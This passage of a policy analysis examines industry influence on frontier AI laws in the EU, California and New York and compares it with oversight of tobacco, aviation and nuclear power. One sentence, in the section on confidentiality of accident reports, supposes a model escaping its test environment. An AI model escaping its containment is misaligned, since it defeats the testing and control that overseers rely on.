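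The delay applies to high-risk systems. Rules for uses such as recruitment and policing moved to December 2027, and rules for AI built into regulated products moved to August 2028. The delay did little for the developers of the largest models, because the duties on general-purpose models, which matter most to frontier AI companies, had applied since August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026 as planned.

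Late technical standards, as well as lobbying, contributed to the delay. European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the standards that would tell companies how to comply, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated research note *AI Act* (2025). The amendments also added prohibitions, including one on AI-made intimate images of people who haven't consented, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*.

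| Request | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Don't treat general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft | Met |
| Put the main duties on businesses that use the models | Google, Microsoft | Mostly refused |
| Codes of conduct without initial sanctions | France, Germany and Italy | Partly met: a voluntary code, with binding duties behind it and fines after a year |
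| Make discrimination an optional risk | Google, Microsoft | Largely met |
| Softer copyright checks | Google, Microsoft and others | Mostly met |
| Lighter external risk assessments | Industry bodies | Mostly refused |
| Pause the Act | European chief executives | Refused for general-purpose models, met for high-risk systems |

According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can now inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of their recent safety incidents. In an open letter, researchers, campaigners and two members of Parliament warned that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves, and urged the EU to build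 the capacity to check those declarations.

### California's SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations in training, ten times the European threshold. Developers would have to write a safety plan and be able to shut a model down, and they could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing a disaster. A new state agency would oversee them, and the attorney general could sue a company for breaking the rules even if nobody had been hurt.

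Anthropic wrote to Wiener in July that it would support the bill if he changed it. It objected to the new agency and to penalties before any harm had happened. In August the legislature removed the agency and limited most penalties to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety, though the attorney general could still ask a court to stop a dangerous practice. Legislators also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar legal standard of "reasonable care", and dropped criminal penalties for lying to the state about safety.

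This is the strongest evidence of company influence in the three cases. Anthropic made its requests in writing and in public, the changes followed within weeks, and Wiener said the amendments responded to those requests, though he had not accepted all of them. Other critics had also attacked the agency and the penalties, so the changes can't be attributed to Anthropic alone. Anthropic then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", although it was not certain.

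Other companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, kept opposing the bill. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. Elon Musk supported it, as did more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, many of whose employers were lobbying against it. Several Democratic members of Congress from California, including Nancy Pelosi, asked for its defeat.

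The bill passed both houses with large majorities, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He wrote that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting. Earlier that month he had publicly raised concern about a "chilling effect", especially on open-source developers, which was one of the industry's main arguments against the bill.

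The governor's stated reason probably doesn't fully explain the veto, because a year later he signed a law that also covers only the largest models. Opposition from companies probably mattered, but Pelosi's may have too. The governor also mentioned in his veto message that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, and he could have wanted to protect that part of the economy even if none of them had contacted him.

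### The working group and SB 53

Newsom asked three academics to advise on what should replace the bill: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of UC Berkeley, and Tino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, who had chaired a discussion at Bletchley Park. They were well qualified, but Li had published an article against SB 1047 and had co-founded an AI company backed by Andreessen Horowitz. The group published a draft report in March 2025, took public comments, and issued the final version in June.

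The report recommended that companies disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents, that outsiders check those practices, and that the law protect whistleblowers. Wiener then added many of these ideas to a new bill, SB 53. A July version would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement before the final vote. That change can't have come from the academics, who had argued for outside checks.

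Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, while technology trade groups opposed it. OpenAI had asked Newsom in August to treat companies as complying with state rules if they signed the EU's Code of Practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. The final law does not go that far, but it lets the state accept federal rules on incident reports in place of its own. Newsom signed the bill exactly one year after his veto.

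| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write it, follow it and publish an edited version | Write it, follow it and publish it |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | No rule |
| Shutting models down | Developers must be able to | No rule |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
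| Main penalty | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, more for repeat offences | Up to $1 million per violation |

Under SB 1047, a developer that spent $100 million on computing power could have been fined $10 million for a first violation. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million, but the state can seek a penalty before any harm occurs. Stelling and colleagues point out that the fines also apply when a company breaks its own safety framework, though it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that SB 53 gives the state no say over whether a company releases a model.

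### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California adopted SB 53. The bill prohibited companies from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations.

In New York, a governor can agree on changes to a bill with legislative leaders before signing it, and Kathy Hochul used this power to bring the Act close to California's law. Edwards (2026) explains in *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI* that the changes removed the prohibition, so companies now only have to address such risks in their safety plans. The maximum penalty fell to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes the signed law as nearly identical to SB 53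 but stronger in some areas.

Companies had lobbied for a weaker bill and got one. But Hochul may also have wanted two large states to have the same rules, which would make both laws easier to follow and defend. President Donald Trump had ordered a campaign against state AI laws days before Hochul signed the Act that December.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers models above the same 10^26 threshold. Its heaviest duties fall on companies with annual revenue of more than $500 million. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, but New York's public records law gives the public no right to see the reports. Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*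 that the office that will receive them got its first full-time employee only in September 2026. An office this small could easily come to depend on the companies' own explanations of what went wrong.

By September 2026, after the summer's accidents, Governor Hochul had changed direction. She said that New York was considering a "kill switch" that would let a company or the government turn off a model in an emergency. Companies had helped to defeat a similar requirement in SB 1047 two years earlier, so a defeated idea can come back when events make it more popular.

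### Federal attempts to override state laws

Companies that dislike state laws can also ask Congress to override them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a large budget bill. Dario Amodei of Anthropic publicly opposed the ban, while several technology companies and investors supported it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. Republican leaders tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but that attempt also failed.

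Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal law already overrides laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

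Lawsuits can help weaken a law even if no court rules in their favor. In 2024, Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions about people. xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026 the state replaced the law with a weaker one before any court had ruled. EPIC said the new version removed many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits probably added to the pressure, but Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts when he signed the original law, and the state had already postponed it once.

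In Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan looked for a compromise. Their draft of June 2026 would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of the leading developers. Unions, consumer groups and House Democrats objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

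The two legislators' FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding "new substantive obligations" for developers on openness about risks, outside audits and incident reports, the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In November, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan published a plan to rewrite the bill as a "floor" that states could exceed. If Congress set a floor requiring incident reports within seven days, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but California would have to shorten its deadline from 15 days to seven. If the federal rule replaced state rules instead, New York's deadline would lengthen to seven days.

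Companies that want one national rule would therefore gain much less from a federal minimum, because states could still set stricter rules. Anthropic says Congress should override state laws only if the federal law is as strong. That position is closer to Trahan's plan than OpenAI's call for a single standard is. By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of these measures.

### How voluntary promises became legal duties

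Much of the content of the new laws came from promises companies made at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024.

| Earlier promise | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a safety framework | Give it to the AI Office | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it |
| Set thresholds for severe risk | Required | Required as part of the framework | Required as part of the framework |
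| Hold back a model that is too risky | Go ahead only if the risks are acceptable | No separate duty | Removed before signature |
| Report publicly on new models | Documents for officials and customers | Public report | Public report |
| Protect unreleased model weights | Required | Describe the protection in the framework | Much as in California |
| Involve outside testers | Usually required | Say how far outsiders took part | Much as in California |

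Some of SB 53's wording is also close to that of the earlier commitments. The White House promises referred to protecting "unreleased model weights", a phrase SB 53 also uses. SB 53 requires companies to disclose "the extent to which" outside evaluators took part, so a company can comply by reporting that none did, as it could under the Seoul text.

A ready-made text helps legislators because they can see that companies are able to meet its requirements, and because companies find it awkward to call a duty impossible after publicly accepting it. Anthropic's support for SB 53 fits this pattern, since the company had published a safety framework two years earlier. By October 2026 Illinois also had a frontier AI law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes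 faster than detailed rules can.

Critics of voluntary promises think that companies make them to delay stronger laws. Some evidence supports this view. France, Germany and Italy explicitly offered codes of conduct as an alternative to prescriptive rules, and OpenAI asked California to accept a voluntary agreement in place of state requirements. At the federal level, more promises followed those of 2023, including the White House accord of September 2026, but Congress passed no general law. However, the EU and California both passed laws within about two years of the first promises, and Newsom didn't cite the promises as a reason to wait in his veto message. Congress rarely passes technology laws of any kind, so the promises may have made little difference there.

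The promises may have had more effect on how strict the laws became. SB 53 requires roughly what the most careful companies were already doing, and it leaves out the audits and shutdown rules that would have required more of them. The former congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues had suggested that large companies want this kind of law. Liability proposals also failed in California, with SB 1047, and in the European Union, where the Commission dropped a proposed directive that would have helped people claim compensation for harm caused by AI.

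The American laws are weaker in one respect than the promises companies made in Seoul, where they said they would hold back models that were too risky. New York's legislature put a similar rule into its bill, but the governor took it out. If the companies meant to keep their promise, the rule would have added little burden, unless they feared that a court would judge the risk differently than they did. That is a legitimate worry about a vague legal standard, but it also means that the promise was acceptable to companies in large part because they would judge the risk themselves.

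AI developers disagreed with one another about these laws. On SB 1047, Anthropic weakened the bill and then cautiously supported it, Musk also supported it, and OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. A year later, OpenAI and Google signed a European code that Meta rejected. Legislators who wanted stricter rules could usually point to at least one developer that accepted them. The law then tended to go as far as that developer would accept, as it did in California.

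Turning a promise into law also doesn't prevent a company from changing what it promised. Under SB 53, a company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which is close to what the Seoul text allowed. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally less than two months after the law took effect, and SB 53 did not require the company to keep that promise.

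## Evidence from other industries on rules about participation

Most AI laws and company promises are too new for anyone to know how they will work over decades. Governments have much longer experience with other dangerous industries, and have varied widely in how much they let those industries take part in policy and oversight. Most countries have agreed to protect health policy from tobacco companies. American aviation regulators let Boeing's own staff do part of the safety checking. After an accident in 1979, American nuclear operators began to inspect one another, backed by a government regulator.

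| | Tobacco | Aviation | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry's role | Kept out of policymaking, in principle | Company staff check some work for the regulator | Companies inspect one another, alongside a regulator | Companies advise on rules and do most of the testing |
| Experts outside the companies | Many | Many | Many | Few for the newest models |
| Benefits of the product | Very small | Large | Large | Large |
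| Companies suffer from one another's accidents | Hardly, since the harm comes from normal use | Sometimes, but a rival may gain customers | Strongly | Partly |

### Tobacco: keeping the industry out

The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, has 183 parties, almost all of them countries. Article 5.3 requires them to protect their tobacco policies "from commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". WHO's 2008 *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3* recommend that officials meet tobacco companies only when "strictly necessary" to regulate them, and in public where possible. The guidelines also recommend that governments refuse voluntary agreements with the industry and any law it has helped to draft, and that they keep its employees off committees that set health policy and off delegations to the treaty's meetings.

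British history helps explain why these rules are so strict. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri, 2025) describes how British governments relied for about thirty years on voluntary agreements that tobacco companies regularly broke. Under a 1972 agreement, cigarette packs could carry "health hints" such as "leave a long stub". A 1989 planning document written for a large tobacco company showed that the industry knew such agreements didn't work. The companies promoted them anyway, to avoid binding rules and gain access to governments. Critics suspect AI companies of the same motive, but no comparable document from an AI company seems to have become public.

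Estimates of how far governments follow Article 5.3 vary considerably. *Firm foundation or neglected cornerstone?* (Ralston, Bialous and Collin, 2022) reviews the older figures. The latest official figures are in *Global progress in implementation of the WHO FCTC* (WHO FCTC Secretariat, 2025), and the campaigners' figures are in *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (Assunta, 2025).

| Measure | Result | Who judged |
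|---|---|---|
| Countries that had taken "some measures" in the previous three years (2021) | 73% | Governments |
| Reporting countries that limit unnecessary contact with the industry (2025) | 44% | Governments |
| Recommendations in the guidelines that countries had carried out (2017) | 16% | Researchers |
| Countries where industry interference got worse between 2023 and 2025 | 46 of 90 | Campaign groups |

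Governments look best in their own reports, partly because a country can report "some measures" after taking only one. The 44% is also a share of only the 129 parties that sent a report, so it represents about 57 countries, or 31% of all parties if none of the others limits contact. Groups that oppose the industry score the campaigners' index from public information, so a country that becomes more open may reveal more interference and look worse.

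Compliance is weak partly because officials outside health ministries often don't know the rule. *Implementing the World Health Organization* (Bhojani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) covers 17 Indian states that had adopted their own versions of the rule. In nine of them, few officials outside the health department knew the policy existed, and only six states had an oversight committee that had met or acted. The industry has also lobbied parliaments. In Slovenia, members copied lobbyists' text into the explanatory notes of a bill, and in Malaysia a deputy health minister admitted that lobbying had defeated a plan to ban tobacco sales to anyone born from 2007 onwards. Uganda has written Article 5.3 into law, but in 2025 its parliament's finance committee invited British American Tobacco's local company to comment on tobacco taxes.

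Protection can also disappear quickly. New Zealand fell from second place in the 2023 index to 53rd in 2025, after it repealed some of the world's strictest plans to end smoking, according to the public health centre PHCC.

It is harder to tell whether the rule improves policy. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Association between Tobacco Industry Interference Index (TIII) and MPOWER measures*, compared 30 countries. Where the interference score was ten points higher, the share of adults who smoked daily was about 1.7 percentage points higher. Tobacco policy also seemed weaker, but one of the paper's two estimates of that link is too uncertain to rule out chance. A larger comparison of 72 countries found a clearer link with policy. But a government that cares about smoking may both avoid the companies and pass strict laws, without one causing the other. In India, officials and campaigners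 said they saw less open interference after their states adopted the policies. That is encouraging, but interference may have continued out of sight.

The simplest rules seem to work best. In *SEATCA Tobacco Industry Interference Index*, Assunta and Dorotheo (2015) found that most of the seven Southeast Asian governments they studied kept the tobacco industry off their treaty delegations. Anyone can check a list of delegates, whereas a rule that allows only "strictly necessary" meetings with the industry depends on officials' own judgment.

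Like tobacco companies, AI companies offer voluntary codes and have several ministries to lobby. But researchers can buy cigarettes and study them without the manufacturer's help, and cigarettes have few benefits that a bad rule could destroy. The treaty's guidelines justify excluding the tobacco industry on the grounds that its products are addictive and lethal. Gilmore and her colleagues argue instead that the conflict comes from a company's duty to make profits, whatever it sells, and that the product only determines how much harm results.

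Gilmore and colleagues are right that AI companies have a conflict of interest, but shutting them out would do more harm than letting them take part. A government that applied the tobacco guidelines to AI would have had to reject the Seoul promises and the White House accord. It would have avoided giving the companies credit for weak promises, but it might also have lost the safety frameworks that California and the EU later wrote into law.

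### Aviation: company staff who work for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft designs in the United States. It doesn't have enough engineers to check everything itself, so it authorises some manufacturers' employees to check work on its behalf. Boeing, for example, pays the employees who do this, but they are supposed to act for the FAA when they approve something.

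The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. False sensor readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames Boeing's engineers and managers and the FAA, whose poor oversight it attributes to regulatory capture. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists a "culture of concealment" and "conflicted representation" among the causes the committee identified. The second refers to Boeing employees who owed loyalty to both the company and the FAA. Democratic staff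 wrote the committee's report, and its Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

The Department of Transportation inspector general's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* reached the narrower and in some ways more worrying conclusion that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but the FAA still didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Boeing's arrangements also failed to ensure that the employees who acted for the FAA were independent enough.

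The inquiries disagreed about whether a stricter process would have helped. Boeing had certified the MAX as a new version of a 1967 design, which exempted it from some newer safety rules. Experts told a special committee appointed by the transportation secretary that certifying it as a completely new aircraft would not have made it safer. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called this conclusion "utterly incorrect". New AI models are often updates too, and a tester who looks only at what has changed may miss how the change affects the rest of the model.

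FAA staff were uninformed and overworked, which explains much of what the inspector general found without assuming that anyone intended to capture the agency. But staff of the Senate Commerce Committee later found that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure. Those tests took place after both crashes, when the FAA had strong reason to be careful.

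The inspector general also noted the FAA's historically excellent safety record, and delegation was part of the system that produced it, so this evidence does not prove that delegation always fails. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that kept delegation but gave the FAA power to approve individual company representatives and banned managers from interfering with their work.

The White House accord leaves AI companies with more freedom than Boeing had. Boeing's staff checked aircraft against government standards, and the FAA could refuse to certify an aircraft. AI companies design their own controls and don't need a certificate.

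Aviation also has accident investigators, pilots' unions and foreign regulators who can question a manufacturer's account, while AI has few equivalents. Aircraft are useful enough that nobody proposes excluding manufacturers from the discussion, and the same is true of AI. Competitors have little reason to police one another, because they can gain from a rival's accident. Airbus overtook Boeing in deliveries in 2019, when airlines could not fly the MAX. An AI company might also win customers after a rival's accident, unless the accident made people distrust all AI.

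### Nuclear power: competitors who inspect one another

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. INPO's teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each plant about every two years. They watch people at work, look for weaknesses and grade the plant. INPO tells the industry's chief executives the grades at a private meeting but doesn't publish them.

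The political scientist Joseph Rees gave the best-known explanation of INPO's success in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*. Another serious accident could have turned the public against every nuclear plant in the country, so each operator had a strong reason to care about how the worst plant was run. Engineers from other plants also knew where to look for problems, and a chief executive whose plant got a bad grade had to face colleagues who might suffer from the next accident.

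American reactors produced about 56% of their potential output in 1980 and about 90% in the early 2000s, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. Nobody knows how much of this improvement the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) caused, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators earned more when their plants ran reliably.

INPO also needed the commission's help. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little result. In March 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board for changes in senior management, and the company's leaders left within about a year. The commission could fine a company or close its plant, and it kept its own inspectors on site. It also recognised INPO's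 system for accrediting training, which gave INPO's judgement more weight.

Peer inspection can miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Neither the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's peer inspection body, nor the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had noticed the damage.

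Frontier AI has some of the conditions that helped INPO. The product has large benefits, only a few companies build it, and engineers at competing companies are probably the best judges of one another's work. The companies also suffer somewhat from one another's accidents. The incidents of summer 2026 happened at only some of the companies that later signed the White House accord.

The differences between nuclear power and AI are at least as important. American electricity companies of the 1980s mostly had local monopolies, so they could show one another their mistakes without losing customers. AI companies compete directly, guard their methods and are already defending an antitrust lawsuit over their public support for a slowdown. The nuclear industry could also hire experts from outside the companies, such as INPO's first president, Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral who had commanded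 the first nuclear submarine.

The closest AI equivalent, the Frontier Model Forum, lets members share information but doesn't inspect them. To inspect them, it would probably need an antitrust waiver and a regulator that could act when a member ignored the Forum's findings. Without the regulator, the strongest sanction would be disapproval from competitors, which was not enough at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant.

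### Expertise and conflicts of interest inside government

The Boeing case gives the strongest support for having testing expertise inside government. The FAA had the legal power to refuse a certificate, but it didn't know enough about MCAS to use that power well. Von Knebel recommends that AI regulators compare their salaries with those in the private sector, raise pay for technical posts and have a budget to commission independent assessments.

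If a government hired 100 engineers and paid each $300,000 a year above its usual rates, the extra pay would cost $30 million a year, less than OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent on federal lobbying from 2024 to September 2026. Other problems may be bigger than the money. Other civil servants would resent the difference in pay, and each additional group with access to unreleased models gives spies another target. People may also treat a government test as a guarantee of safety, so a missed danger could do more damage than if the government had never tested the model.

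Governments can also borrow company engineers for a year or two. This is cheaper, but the knowledge leaves with the engineers unless they train permanent staff. Evidence on the revolving door is mixed. Von Knebel cites some studies which found that companies preferred to hire tough regulators, and others which found that officials favoured an industry more in the year before they joined it.

Von Knebel suggests that regulators wait at least two years before joining a company they oversaw. Several generations of AI models can appear in that time, so the rule would greatly reduce the value of inside knowledge. It would also deter engineers from taking regulatory jobs if they didn't want to leave their field for so long. Governments could pay former officials during the wait, which would cost more but deter fewer applicants.

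Some of the tobacco rules would suit AI without excluding the companies. Governments could require officials to sell their shares in AI companies, penalise companies for giving false information, and keep company employees off committees that decide policy, while still letting the companies give evidence to those committees. Without a seat on the committees, companies might feel less committed to the resulting policy and be less willing to sign voluntary agreements.

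Gilmore and colleagues would let companies advise on how to carry out a policy, but not on what the policy should be. This distinction is hard to apply to AI. Deciding which models a law covers is a policy choice, but officials may need a developer to tell them that a proposed threshold would miss the most dangerous models.

### Published records and the loss of candour

Von Knebel also wants regulators to disclose every substantive meeting with a company, including the topics. Two regulators in Peru go further and publish a table listing each comment they receive on a draft rule, who made it, and why the regulator accepted or rejected it. A table like this would take a lot of staff time, but it would give researchers much of the evidence about influence that they lack in AI policy, because it would show which requests succeeded and the reasons officials gave.

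People speak less freely when others may quote them, so the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) gave safety reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on condition that they stay private. Campaigners from Public Citizen sued for the reports, but in 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the commission to withhold them. An engineer at an AI company has similar reasons for caution, because a frank description of how a model escaped its test environment could end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit.

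A common compromise is the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that the Forum for Cooperation on AI used it for a discussion in July 2026. The rule gives the same protection to an engineer who admits a mistake and a lobbyist who asks for an exemption.

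Governments would do better to treat technical reports of accidents differently from requests to change a rule. They could keep the reports confidential, at least for a time, and publish every request. They could also publish the names, dates and topics of most meetings without much loss of candour, though they would need to delay publication for some, such as those about weaknesses in encryption. Companies could still make requests at private dinners or through other organisations, as tobacco companies have done, so officials would have to record those contacts too.

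### Changing the summits

The two-track format that Velasco and colleagues propose for the AI summits could preserve some of the candour of the Bletchley Park summit by holding small technical meetings. Its main drawback is that somebody must decide who gets into those meetings.

Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, object to the existing separation between government decisions and civil society discussions. They describe a "participation paradox" in which organisers invite civil society to speak but rarely let it help set the agenda. They prefer "mingled tracks", where governments, companies and civil society deliberate together. Organisers could combine the two ideas by planning the agenda with all these groups and giving independent specialists places in the small meetings. Those meetings would then be somewhat less frank,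 but companies would find it harder to present a disputed technical claim as settled.

Velasco and colleagues also want a permanent secretariat, which would keep records and contacts from one summit to the next and let civil society groups plan further ahead. Governments would have to pay for it, and each host would lose some control over the agenda, and that control is part of the appeal of hosting. The tobacco treaty has a permanent secretariat, yet 54 of its 183 parties didn't submit a report in 2025. A secretariat for the AI summits would have even less authority because the summits aren't based on a treaty.

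Paying participants' expenses would help people who can't afford to attend. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* points out that Geneva is one of the world's most expensive cities and that visas are another barrier. If 100 people each needed 5,000 francs for travel and accommodation, the total would be 500,000 francs, about 8% of what the Swiss government expects to spend on the 2027 summit. But Hickok and colleagues warn that participants also need time and expert help to prepare.

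Canada's energy regulator pays non-profit groups and individuals to prepare evidence for its hearings, which is probably a better model than a travel grant. But whoever distributes the money can favour friendly groups, and companies can set up organisations that claim to represent the public. An independent panel could choose the recipients and require them to disclose their other funding.

Public tracking of summit promises is the cheapest of these reforms, and the Partnership on AI has already said it will do this. But tracking may have limited effect. Campaigners have published the tobacco index since 2019, and in the latest edition more countries' scores worsened than improved. INPO's grades had more effect, although they were kept from the public, because a company's peers saw them and a regulator could close its plant. A tracker of AI promises would have more effect if insurers, investors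 or regulators used its results.

Tracking may also encourage companies and governments to promise less, since a vague or easy promise is safer than one they might be seen to break. The tracker would need to record when a new promise is weaker than the one it replaces.
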